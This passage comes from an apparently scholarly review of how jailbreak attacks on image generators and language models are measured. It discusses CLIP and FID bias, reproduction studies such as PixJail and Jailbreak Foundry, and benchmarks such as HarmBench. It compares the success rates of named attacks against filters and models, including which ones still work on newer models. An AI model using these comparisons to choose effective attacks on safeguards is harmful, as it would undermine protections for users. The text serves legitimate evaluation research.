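| MIND, with Vicuna | 1,086 | 0.305 | 112.97 |
| MMA | 721 | 0.335 | 110.68 |
| JailFuzzer | 321 | 0.302 | 167.89 |
| SneakyPrompt | 205 | 0.307 | 210.37 |
| MJA | 191 | 0.297 | 138.60 |
| DACA | 114 | 0.329 | 218.69 |

The table omits Ring-A-Bell, because its reported average doesn't match its separate results.

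Their argument is plausible for the CLIP score but incomplete for FID, because having few images worsens the rivals' FIDs. DACA has the second-highest CLIP score in the table but the worst FID, probably in part because it has few images. A small number of images can't be the only cause of high FIDs, since SneakyPrompt and MJA have about the same number of successes but their FIDs differ by 72 points. It is also unclear which images the FID covers, because the main text describes the scores as based on successful attacks, but according to the supplement, FID uses all generated images.

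MMA's CLIP score is clearly higher than MIND's, but this could be a selection effect if MMA succeeds only on easier prompts. MMA and both versions of MIND succeeded on all 95 prompts against one of the text filters, so comparing their scores on that test would remove the selection of prompts. But Yang, Zhang and colleagues report only the averages over all 16 tests.

### A better attack with a lower score

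In this invented example, two attacks each get 100 base prompts, 50 easy and 50 hard. Attack A gets only the easy ones past the filter, and each image has a CLIP score of 0.30. Attack B gets the same 50 past the filter with scores of 0.31, plus 40 of the hard ones with scores of 0.26.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images returned | 50 | 90 |
| Average CLIP score of returned images | 0.300 | 0.288 |
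| Average on the 50 prompts that both passed | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| Average on all 100 prompts, with blocked prompts as 0 | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Images with a score of at least 0.26 | 50 | 90 |

B's average is (50 × 0.31 + 40 × 0.26)/90 = 0.288. A paper that reported only this average would make B look less faithful, although B scored better on every prompt where both attacks succeeded and also succeeded on 40 prompts where A failed.

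Scoring blocked prompts as 0 would correct the ranking. Jiang and colleagues do this when they train PromptTune, but not when they report its FID. But even a poor match usually scores well above 0, so the average would mostly reflect the bypass rate.

The direction of the error is harder to predict for FID. A's images come from easier prompts, which may lower its FID, but there are fewer of them, which raises it. If the reference set covers all 100 prompts, A's images also lack whole subjects that the reference set contains, which raises its FID further.

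### SneakyPrompt's FID values

In the SneakyPrompt preprint, the two conditions with the lowest bypass rates also have the highest one-time FIDs against the unfiltered images. The preprint gives the sizes of the reference sets but not the number of attack images behind each FID. The third column assumes one image for each of the 200 base prompts that succeeded:

| Filter | One-time bypass | Images, if one per success | FID | Average similarity to base prompt |
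|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 100% | 200 | 104.25 | 0.291 |
| Stable Diffusion's own | 100% | 200 | 108.31 | 0.289 |
| CLIP-based image classifier | 100% | 200 | 135.06 | 0.271 |
| Image classifier | 100% | 200 | 136.15 | 0.276 |
| Text classifier | 78.84% | About 158 | 156.24 | 0.267 |
| DALL·E 2's own | 57.15% | About 114 | 164.12 | Not given |

The dog/cat filter is missing from the table because it has a different reference set. (The preprint's text gives the highest similarity as 0.289, but its table goes up to 0.291.)

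Missing images may account for part of the pattern, but probably not most of it. In the X-ray experiment, reducing the number of images from 150 to 60 raised FID by about 11%. The text classifier's FID is 50% higher than the keyword list's, though their image counts differ by much less. FID also varies by about 32 points among the four filters with a bypass rate of 100%.

The similarity scores suggest a real loss of meaning, because an average similarity doesn't systematically rise or fall with the number of images. The text classifier has the lowest average. Stricter filters most likely forced SneakyPrompt to change the prompts more, though this is an inference. For DALL·E 2, the different generator is another possible cause of the loss.

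Image-quality scores are safer to compare between methods with the same bypass rate. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, SneakyPrompt and TextBugger both reached 100% one-time success, with FIDs of 108.31 and 165.94 respectively. If both scores come from the same number of images, TextBugger's images are probably less faithful.

FID also rises on re-use even when no images are lost. Every prompt that had bypassed the keyword list did so again, yet the FID rose from 104.25 to 134.70. SneakyPrompt's search had kept images that closely matched the request, whereas re-use generates images from a new random seed without that selection.

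### Scoring the same prompts

The most direct way to avoid selection bias when comparing two attacks is to score them only on prompts where both got past the filter. This also gives them equal numbers of images. FID would also need a reference set made from the same prompts.

When a paper compares many attacks, the set of prompts on which all of them succeeded can become very small. In the MIND study, DACA succeeded on only one of 95 prompts against the text classifier, so the shared set had at most one prompt. Comparing two attacks at a time keeps more of the data. The paper still has to report the bypass rate alongside the result, because a score on shared prompts leaves out the prompts on which only one attack succeeded.

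Even when attacks are compared on the same prompts, an image filter can distort the scores. It tends to remove the images that look most like the unsafe request, so the remaining images may match the request less closely than the attack's typical output.

On an open model, experimenters can avoid this by switching the filters off and generating an image for every adversarial prompt. Chen and colleagues' scores evidently also include images from prompts that a filter would have blocked. One of their baselines, QF-PGD, has the same CLIP score of 0.2758 for all six text filters, although its bypass rate ranges from 7.5% to 70%. This score is a fair measure of how well the attack preserves meaning in general, but it doesn't describe the few images that an attacker would receive from a well-defended system.

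Using equal numbers of images removes one source of bias in FID, but not the differences in slope that Chong and Forsyth found. They propose calculating FID at several sample sizes, fitting a straight line against 1/N, where N is the number of images, and extending it to 1/N = 0. This worked well with 50,000 images. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried it with 150, it closed only 36% of the gap to the full-set value, because the straight line no longer fits when there are far fewer images than features.

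The *Kernel Inception Distance* (KID) is a better choice for small sets. It uses the same kind of features but compares images in pairs:

KID = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set R − 2 × average similarity between A and R

KID's averages within each set leave out pairs that match an image with itself. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average for any number of images. KID changed by less than 1% on the same reduced sets of X-rays that inflated FID. It agreed with FID on the best generator in 38 of the 42 groups.

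KID is unbiased, but it can still be imprecise. Chong and Forsyth mention its relatively high variance as a likely reason why few researchers use it, and a KID computed from three images would still be mostly noise. KID also can't correct for easy prompts, because it is computed only from the images that weren't left out.

### Making meaning part of success

A paper can also make fidelity a condition of success, as Sheng and colleagues do in *PIXJAIL* with a CLIP threshold of 0.26. The success rate is then the share of all valid prompts that get past the filter and reach the threshold. As long as blocked prompts count as valid, they lower the score instead of being left out. In the invented example, attack A would score 50% and attack B 90%.

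Yang, Zhang and colleagues applied the same threshold to MIND. With the Vicuna model, MIND's success rate fell from 80.00% to 74.74% against the text classifier, and from 55.79% to 47.37% against SLD. They didn't rescore the rival attacks, so it's unclear whether MIND's lead grew or shrank.

One result is also inconsistent. With Llama on the SDXL generator, the stricter rule lowered the success rate from 97.89% to 95.79% and the average CLIP score from 0.3174 to 0.3139. But removing images that score below 0.26 can only raise an average of 0.3174, so either one figure is wrong or the two rows come from different images.

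A threshold of 0.26 is stricter for some generators than for others. The same OptJail prompts averaged 0.2762 on FLUX.1 but 0.2578 on SDXL, so the average SDXL score falls below the threshold. Part of that drop may be a real loss of meaning, since Chen and colleagues optimised the prompts for FLUX.1. To separate that loss from differences in how the generators score, a paper could report how many images from the unmodified prompts reach the threshold on each generator without a filter.

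Plotting the success rate at every threshold avoids relying on a single one. In the invented example, B leads by 90 to 50 at a threshold of 0.26, ties at 0.28 and leads by 50 to 0 at 0.305. B is never behind, so no threshold favors the other attack. If two curves cross, the better attack depends on how closely the image has to match the request.

Drawing such a curve requires only the saved scores from one run, whereas SneakyPrompt's threshold test repeated the search for each threshold. The curve can be unfair to attacks that, like SneakyPrompt, stop searching once they reach a score of 0.26. Because these attacks don't continue searching for a better image, their curves will tend to fall steeply just above that value.

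### Checking CLIP against people

All of these uses of CLIP assume that a higher score means a better match in the eyes of a person. Chen and colleagues tested this with four annotators, who labelled how well 200 images matched their base prompts:

| Human label | CLIP below 0.23 | CLIP 0.23 to 0.26 | CLIP above 0.26 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not aligned | 39 | 7 | 3 | 49 |
| Partially aligned | 5 | 47 | 8 | 60 |
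| Fully aligned | 4 | 9 | 78 | 91 |
| Total | 48 | 63 | 89 | 200 |

If each CLIP range stands for one label, CLIP and the annotators agree on 164 images, or 82%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.72. Of the 89 images above 0.26, 78 were fully aligned and only three were not aligned at all. The threshold excluded 13 of the 91 images that the annotators considered fully aligned. The threshold therefore works reasonably well for estimating a success rate, but its errors are too large to distinguish two attacks whose success rates differ by a few percentage points.

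The 0.26 threshold is much less suitable if a partial match counts as success. It would then miss 65 of 151 acceptable images, because most partial matches score between 0.23 and 0.26. A cutoff of 0.26 therefore in effect requires the image to match the whole request.

The counts combine all 200 images, so they can't show whether CLIP makes different mistakes for different attacks. OptJail and SneakyPrompt use CLIP to guide their searches, which can inflate their CLIP scores, just as using the same detector to guide and judge an attack can inflate its results. People could label a random sample of the images above the threshold for each attack to measure how CLIP's mistakes differ between them.

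## Reproductions and shared benchmarks

Other researchers can test a published attack in two ways. In a *matched reproduction*, they rerun it with the prompts, target, judge and budget from the original paper and compare their success rate with the published one. Under a *common protocol*, they run many attacks on the same prompts and targets with the same judge and compare the attacks with one another.

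A successful reproduction is evidence that the published number wasn't a fluke or a coding error. It can't show that the number is meaningful, because the rerun keeps every flaw in the original design. If the original experiment sampled 392 responses for one attack and only one for its rival, the rerun will too. A shared protocol removes such mismatches if it holds the right settings constant, but its ranking holds only for the prompts, filters and judge that its designers chose.

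### Eleven image attacks, tested both ways

Sheng and colleagues did both for text-to-image attacks. In their system, PixJail, language-model agents read a paper, write code for the attack and its evaluation, and check the code against the paper. Official code existed for seven of the eleven attacks, and the agents rebuilt the other four from the papers alone. In the table, SD stands for Stable Diffusion, SDXL is a larger version, and GPT-image-2 is a commercial OpenAI model.

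| Attack | Official code | Published | Rerun, paper's settings | Common protocol, SD 1.4 | SD 1.5 | SDXL | GPT-image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Yes | 100% | 100% | 53.0% | 54.7% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| JailFuzzer | Yes | 100% | 100% | 50.3% | 55.2% | 67.4% | 1.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Yes | 93.7% | 90.5% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 60.2% | 3.1% |
| JPA | Yes | 90.9% | 91.1% | 49.7% | 50.0% | 53.0% | 3.3% |
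| DiffZOO | Yes | 59% | 59.6% | 63.0% | 59.1% | 66.9% | 0.0% |
| MMA | Yes | 54.2% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 59.7% | 52.7% | 0.8% |
| DACA | Yes | 30% | 28.3% | 94.5% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 2.4% |
| PGJ | No | 100% | 92.8% | 63.5% | 69.6% | 86.7% | 0.0% |
| R2A | No | 90% | 73.9% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 91.7% | 3.9% |
| HTS | No | 81.5% | 89.4% | 64.1% | 64.1% | 75.7% | 2.7% |
| Low-Effort | No | 71.5% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 63.1% | 91.1% | 1.9% |

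Sheng and colleagues report a mean error of 2.1% and a median of 0% for the reruns. Both figures use signed gaps, so R2A's 16.1-point shortfall and HTS's 7.9-point overshoot partly cancel. The mean absolute gap is 3.8 points and the median is 1.7. The attacks with official code missed by 1.4 points on average, and the four without it by 7.9.

Some of the original results are also easy to match. In SneakyPrompt's original tests, brute-force search and TextBugger also reached 100% one-time success, so even a badly rebuilt SneakyPrompt might score 100%. Matching its re-use rate of 69.35% or its average of 9.51 queries would have been a stricter check.

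The common protocol nearly reversed the ranking of the six attacks, out of eleven, that were originally tested on SD 1.4. Under their own papers' settings, SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer scored highest of the six and DACA scored lowest. Under shared settings on the same generator, DACA scored highest, and SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer scored lowest. Published rates are therefore a very poor guide to which of these attacks is stronger.

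The paper doesn't name the shared prompts or the judge, and its results have no row for unmodified prompts. Four attacks scored between 49.7% and 53.0% on SD 1.4, but the unmodified prompts could score close to that without any attack. For comparison, the prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt succeeded 79% of the time without an attack or a filter.

### Agreement that the procedure builds in

PixJail compares the result of each rerun with the published rate. If the gap exceeds a tolerance, the agents revise and rebuild the attack and the evaluation. PixJail keeps the new version if its result is at least as close to the published rate as the previous version's.

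This procedure involves more checking for bugs when the reproduced score differs from the original than when the two match. The extra checking is sensible because a mismatch often means the new code is wrong. But if an error in the original paper inflated its score, the procedure would also favour a reproduction that repeated the error.

Suppose that each rebuild misses the published rate by a random amount, normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. A single rebuild would miss by 8.0 points on average. Building each attack twice and keeping the version closer to the published rate would cut the average miss to 4.7 points, even though neither version is more faithful than the other.

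PixJail rebuilds only after a large miss, so it gains less than this. R2A's remaining gap of 16.1 points also shows that reproduced results can still differ from the published ones after this procedure. But the results table lists only the final gaps, so a reader can't tell how much rebuilding narrowed them. It would be a cleaner test to freeze the code before comparing the numbers. Alternatively, the agents could correct the code against one published result and then check it against another from the same paper, such as the rate for a different filter.

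### One attack, scores from 20% to 100%

SneakyPrompt is a common baseline, so several papers have measured it. Some of their scores are far below the original ones:

| Source of the score | Filter | Prompts | Generator | What counts as success | One-time | Re-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt's inventors | Stable Diffusion's own | 200 written by ChatGPT | SD 1.4 | Passes filter and, in the preprint's definition, keeps unsafe meaning | 100% | 69.35% |
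| SneakyPrompt's inventors | Keyword list | Same 200 | SD 1.4 | Passes filter and, in the preprint's definition, keeps unsafe meaning | 100% | 100% |
| Sheng and colleagues, rerun | As in the original | Same 200 | SD 1.4 | Passes filter | 100% | |
| Sheng and colleagues, common protocol | Shared filter | Shared set | SD 1.4 | Passes filter and satisfies a judge | 53.0% | |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion's own | 95 sexual prompts from I2P | SD 1.5 | NudeNet flags the image | 20.00% | |
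| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Keyword list | Same 95 | SD 1.5 | NudeNet flags the image | 29.47% | |
| Wen and colleagues | Text-image filter plus Stable Diffusion's own | NSFW-200 | SD 1.4 | Passes both, NudeNet flags the image | 33.63% | 30.11% |
| Wen and colleagues | Text-image filter plus Stable Diffusion's own | I2P | SD 1.4 | Passes both, Q16 flags the image | 46.64% | 59.36% |
| Wen and colleagues | Text-image filter plus Stable Diffusion's own | UnsafeDiff | SD 1.4 | Passes both, Q16 flags the image | 51.02% | 76.30% |

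The generator's version explains almost none of this. Under PixJail's common protocol, SneakyPrompt scored 53.0% on SD 1.4 and 54.7% on SD 1.5.

A smaller search budget is also an unlikely cause. In the original tests, SneakyPrompt needed fewer than ten queries on average against either filter, so a moderate cut from its limit of 60 would have had little effect. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced MIND, describe their baselines without giving a query limit. Wen and colleagues report that SneakyPrompt averaged as many as 39.96 queries, so their searches were not short.

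The studies' results most likely differ because each study checks for success differently, and the keyword filter results are the best evidence of this. That filter checks only the prompt, and SneakyPrompt gets past it by replacing the listed words. Most of the fall from 100% to 29.47% therefore probably happens after the filter, when NudeNet checks the image and detects no nudity.

The prompts and the detector can't be the whole reason, because MMA scored 96.84% with the same prompts, filter and detector. SneakyPrompt's search checks meaning only by CLIP similarity, and a picture can reach the threshold without the sexual content. Under the preprint's definition, a bypass must also keep the picture's unsafe meaning, but a picture without the sexual content could still have counted as a success if CLIP similarity was the only check.

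With an image filter, using NudeNet as the judge costs even more, because each success then requires the two detectors to disagree.

Success rates also depend on the choice of prompts and detector. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also tested SneakyPrompt on 100 violent prompts, with Q16 as the detector. Its success rate was 43% on SDXL and 58% against the defence SLD, compared with 5.26% and 6.32% for the sexual prompts. Because the prompts and the detector changed together, their effects can't be separated.

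Wen and colleagues may have introduced another mismatch. They describe NSFW-200, the usual name for SneakyPrompt's 200 prompts, as containing only adult material. The original set also includes violent scenes, which would count as failures under a nudity detector however well the attack worked. They also run their text-image filter alongside Stable Diffusion's own, so an attack has to bypass both.

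An error in someone's copy of SneakyPrompt could also have lowered a score. To find out, experimenters can start from the original settings and change one thing at a time, beginning with the judge, since changing it requires no new search if they saved the images.

### Three protocols, three winners

The studies by Yang, Zhang and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues are common protocols too, since each runs its baselines on shared prompts with a shared judge. Five attacks appear in both of them and in PixJail:

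| Attack | Sheng and colleagues, SD 1.4 | Yang, Zhang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's own filter | Wen and colleagues, text-image filter, I2P, one-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 94.5% | 5.26% | 30.03% |
| MMA | 60.3% | 49.47% | 12.01% |
| SneakyPrompt | 53.0% | 20.00% | 46.64% |
| JailFuzzer | 50.3% | 12.63% | 43.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 49.7% | 2.11% | 33.61% |

A different attack ranks first in each study, and MMA ranges from first to last. Most of the gaps are too large to be explained by sampling error. Using one protocol makes attacks comparable within a study, but the attack that ranks first may not do so with another filter and judge. An advantage of Sheng and colleagues' comparison is that they were not promoting an attack of their own.

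### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

Two benchmarks from 2024, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, were meant to give language-model studies a common basis. Both supplied fixed prompts and judges. JailbreakBench also included a public store of the prompts that attacks had produced, so that others could rerun them.

Robey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes a chapter on JailbreakBench. The benchmark has 100 harmful behaviours, ten in each of ten categories, chosen with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. Llama-3-70B, an open language model, serves as the judge. The results give each attack's success rate and average number of queries and tokens.

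Reporting the resources each attack uses is useful, but the amounts can still differ because each attack has its own configuration. In one of Robey's tests of PAIR on these behaviours, for example, the attack could run 30 parallel searches of three rounds each. Another paper could use the same prompts and judge, give PAIR a tenth of that budget, and still accurately report using JailbreakBench.

### Thirty language-model attacks

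*Jailbreak Foundry*, on which PixJail builds, rebuilt 30 attacks on language models, 22 with official code and eight from the papers alone. It tested each in one setting from the original paper. The reruns scored 0.26 percentage points higher than the papers on average, with gaps from −16 to +20 points. The average gap without signs was 5.7 points. (Three of the listed gaps don't match the rates beside them, and correcting them gives 5.9.)

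*Jailbreak Foundry* also revises its code, but only when a rerun falls more than 10 points short, and it keeps the revision if the score doesn't drop. Revisions to six attacks reduced their average shortfall from 16.2 to 7.6 points, which raised the mean across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points. Without these extra revisions, the average gap would still have been small, at around −1.5 points.

The rule never triggers when a rerun scores too high, although a rerun that scores 20 points too high is as unfaithful as one that scores 20 points too low. The largest overshoot, for an attack called SATA-MLM, occurred partly because the rebuilt version had stronger retries than the original.

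*Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt five attacks with and without their official code to test how much the code matters. Their average success rate was 66.5% when rebuilt from the papers alone and 86.3% when the code was also used, compared with a published average of 77.0%. For one attack, GTA, access to the code added 48.6 points. *Jailbreak Foundry* attributes such gains mainly to details that papers leave out, such as default settings and the exact output format. Some of the five were chosen because their reruns had exceeded the published results by the most, so the gap above the published average is probably larger than it would be for typical attacks.

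The same 30 attacks then ran on ten models under a common protocol. The prompts came from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the responses. Average success ranged from 78.8% on GPT-3.5-Turbo to 9.13% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Half the attacks never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, but one reached 82%. A model's average is therefore a poor guide to its worst case, and a test with only a few attacks could have missed that weakness.

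The best kind of attack also depended on the target. On GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's replies averaged 71.5%, while those that draw many candidates and keep the best averaged 45.0%. On GPT-5.1, the first group averaged 26.8% and the second 50.9%. Each attack ran with its published budget, so these averages reflect differences in resources as well as in method.

### Thirteen attacks on ten models

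Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models using HarmBench prompts. ReNeLLM, which uses a helper model to rewrite the request, had the highest average success rate (66.6%), and Best-of-N had the lowest (about 18%).

Best-of-N scored much lower in Xu and colleagues' study than in the budget-matched tests by He and colleagues. It succeeded on 11.0% of requests against Llama 3 8B in the first study, and on 96.0% after 100 calls against the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B in the second. The studies also used different prompts and judges, but the number of attempts is an obvious possible explanation, since the attack works by trying repeatedly.

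Xu and colleagues report that the attacks used very different numbers of tokens. On Llama 3 8B, an attack with fixed code templates used about 890 tokens and succeeded on 57.5% of requests, while PAIR used about 74,000 tokens and succeeded on 37.0%. The most successful attack on that model, LLM-Adaptive, reached 97.0% but used about 444,000 tokens, about 500 times as many as the templates.

LLM-Adaptive is also an example of how an average can mislead. It scored at least 91% on six of the ten models and at most 5% on the other four, so its average of about 58% is far from its score on any model. Its place in the ranking depends on how many vulnerable and resistant models the experimenters included.

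Their stability scores are defined as the spread of success rates across requests, but the published values match the spread of ten yes-or-no outcomes on a single request. A method that always fails also counts as stable, so Best-of-N, which usually fails, looks much steadier with a score of 0.16 than ReNeLLM does with 0.44.

Another weakness of public prompts is that developers can train new models to refuse them. Xu and colleagues ran two further experiments to check for this and concluded that exposure to HarmBench could not fully explain why some newer models did better.

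Their results show a less clear divide between models from before 2025 and later ones than they describe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both listed as 2025 models, had average attack success rates of about 23%. The rate was 61.8% for Qwen3-235B, also from 2025, and 61.9% for a small Mistral model from 2023. The developer seems to matter at least as much as the release date.

### Targets that change

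Researchers can't repeat an attack on a commercial model once its owner has replaced it, even if they reproduce the code perfectly. SneakyPrompt got past DALL·E 2's filter for 57.15% of prompts. Wen and colleagues measured SneakyPrompt's one-time rates at between 21% and 26% on DALL·E 3, and Sheng and colleagues measured zero on GPT-image-2. The three studies used different prompts and definitions of success, so their figures can't be used to measure the decline. PixJail provides better evidence that the target matters, because it used shared prompts and the same judge, and SneakyPrompt still scored more than 50% on all three open generators.

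*Jailbreak Foundry* allows a closer comparison for language models, because it ran the same rebuilt attacks on several generations of OpenAI's models:

| Attack | Year of paper | Rerun on the older model | Common protocol, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 2023 | 42.0% (GPT-4) | 0% |
| TAP | 2023 | 86.0% (GPT-4o) | 0% |
| AIM | 2025 | 88.0% (GPT-4) | 0% |
| AIR | 2024 | 100% (GPT-4o) | 78% |
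| JAIL-CON-CVT | 2025 | 78.1% (GPT-4o) | 90% |
| JAIL-CON-CIT | 2025 | 90.6% (GPT-4o) | 94% |

The prompts for the last three attacks differed between the two columns, but that can hardly explain the contrast with the first three. JAIL-CON-CIT led TAP by about 5 points on GPT-4o and by 94 on GPT-5.1. A paper that introduced JAIL-CON-CIT with only the GPT-5.1 result would make TAP look ineffective, even though TAP worked nearly as well as JAIL-CON-CIT on GPT-4o.

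This tends to favour new attacks, because developers have had years to train their models against the well-known methods that papers use as baselines but haven't yet been able to respond to an unpublished one. AIM also scored zero despite dating from 2025, so age isn't the only factor.

Attack results on a commercial model can stay similar over time. The 2023 papers on PAIR and DeepInception reported attack success rates of 62.0% and 41.6% on GPT-4. More than two years later, *Jailbreak Foundry* measured 64.0% and 42.0%, without the extra revisions it made after large misses. Providers often keep dated versions of a model available, so others may be able to repeat a test if the exact version is recorded.

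If stored attack prompts, such as JailbreakBench's, stop working on a new version of the target model, the attack might still find others if it ran again. Testing the old prompts and also rerunning the attack would show whether the attack itself has stopped working or only those prompts have. Testing an open model with fixed weights alongside the commercial one would show whether a drop in the success rate comes from a change in the target or in the experimenter's own code or judge.
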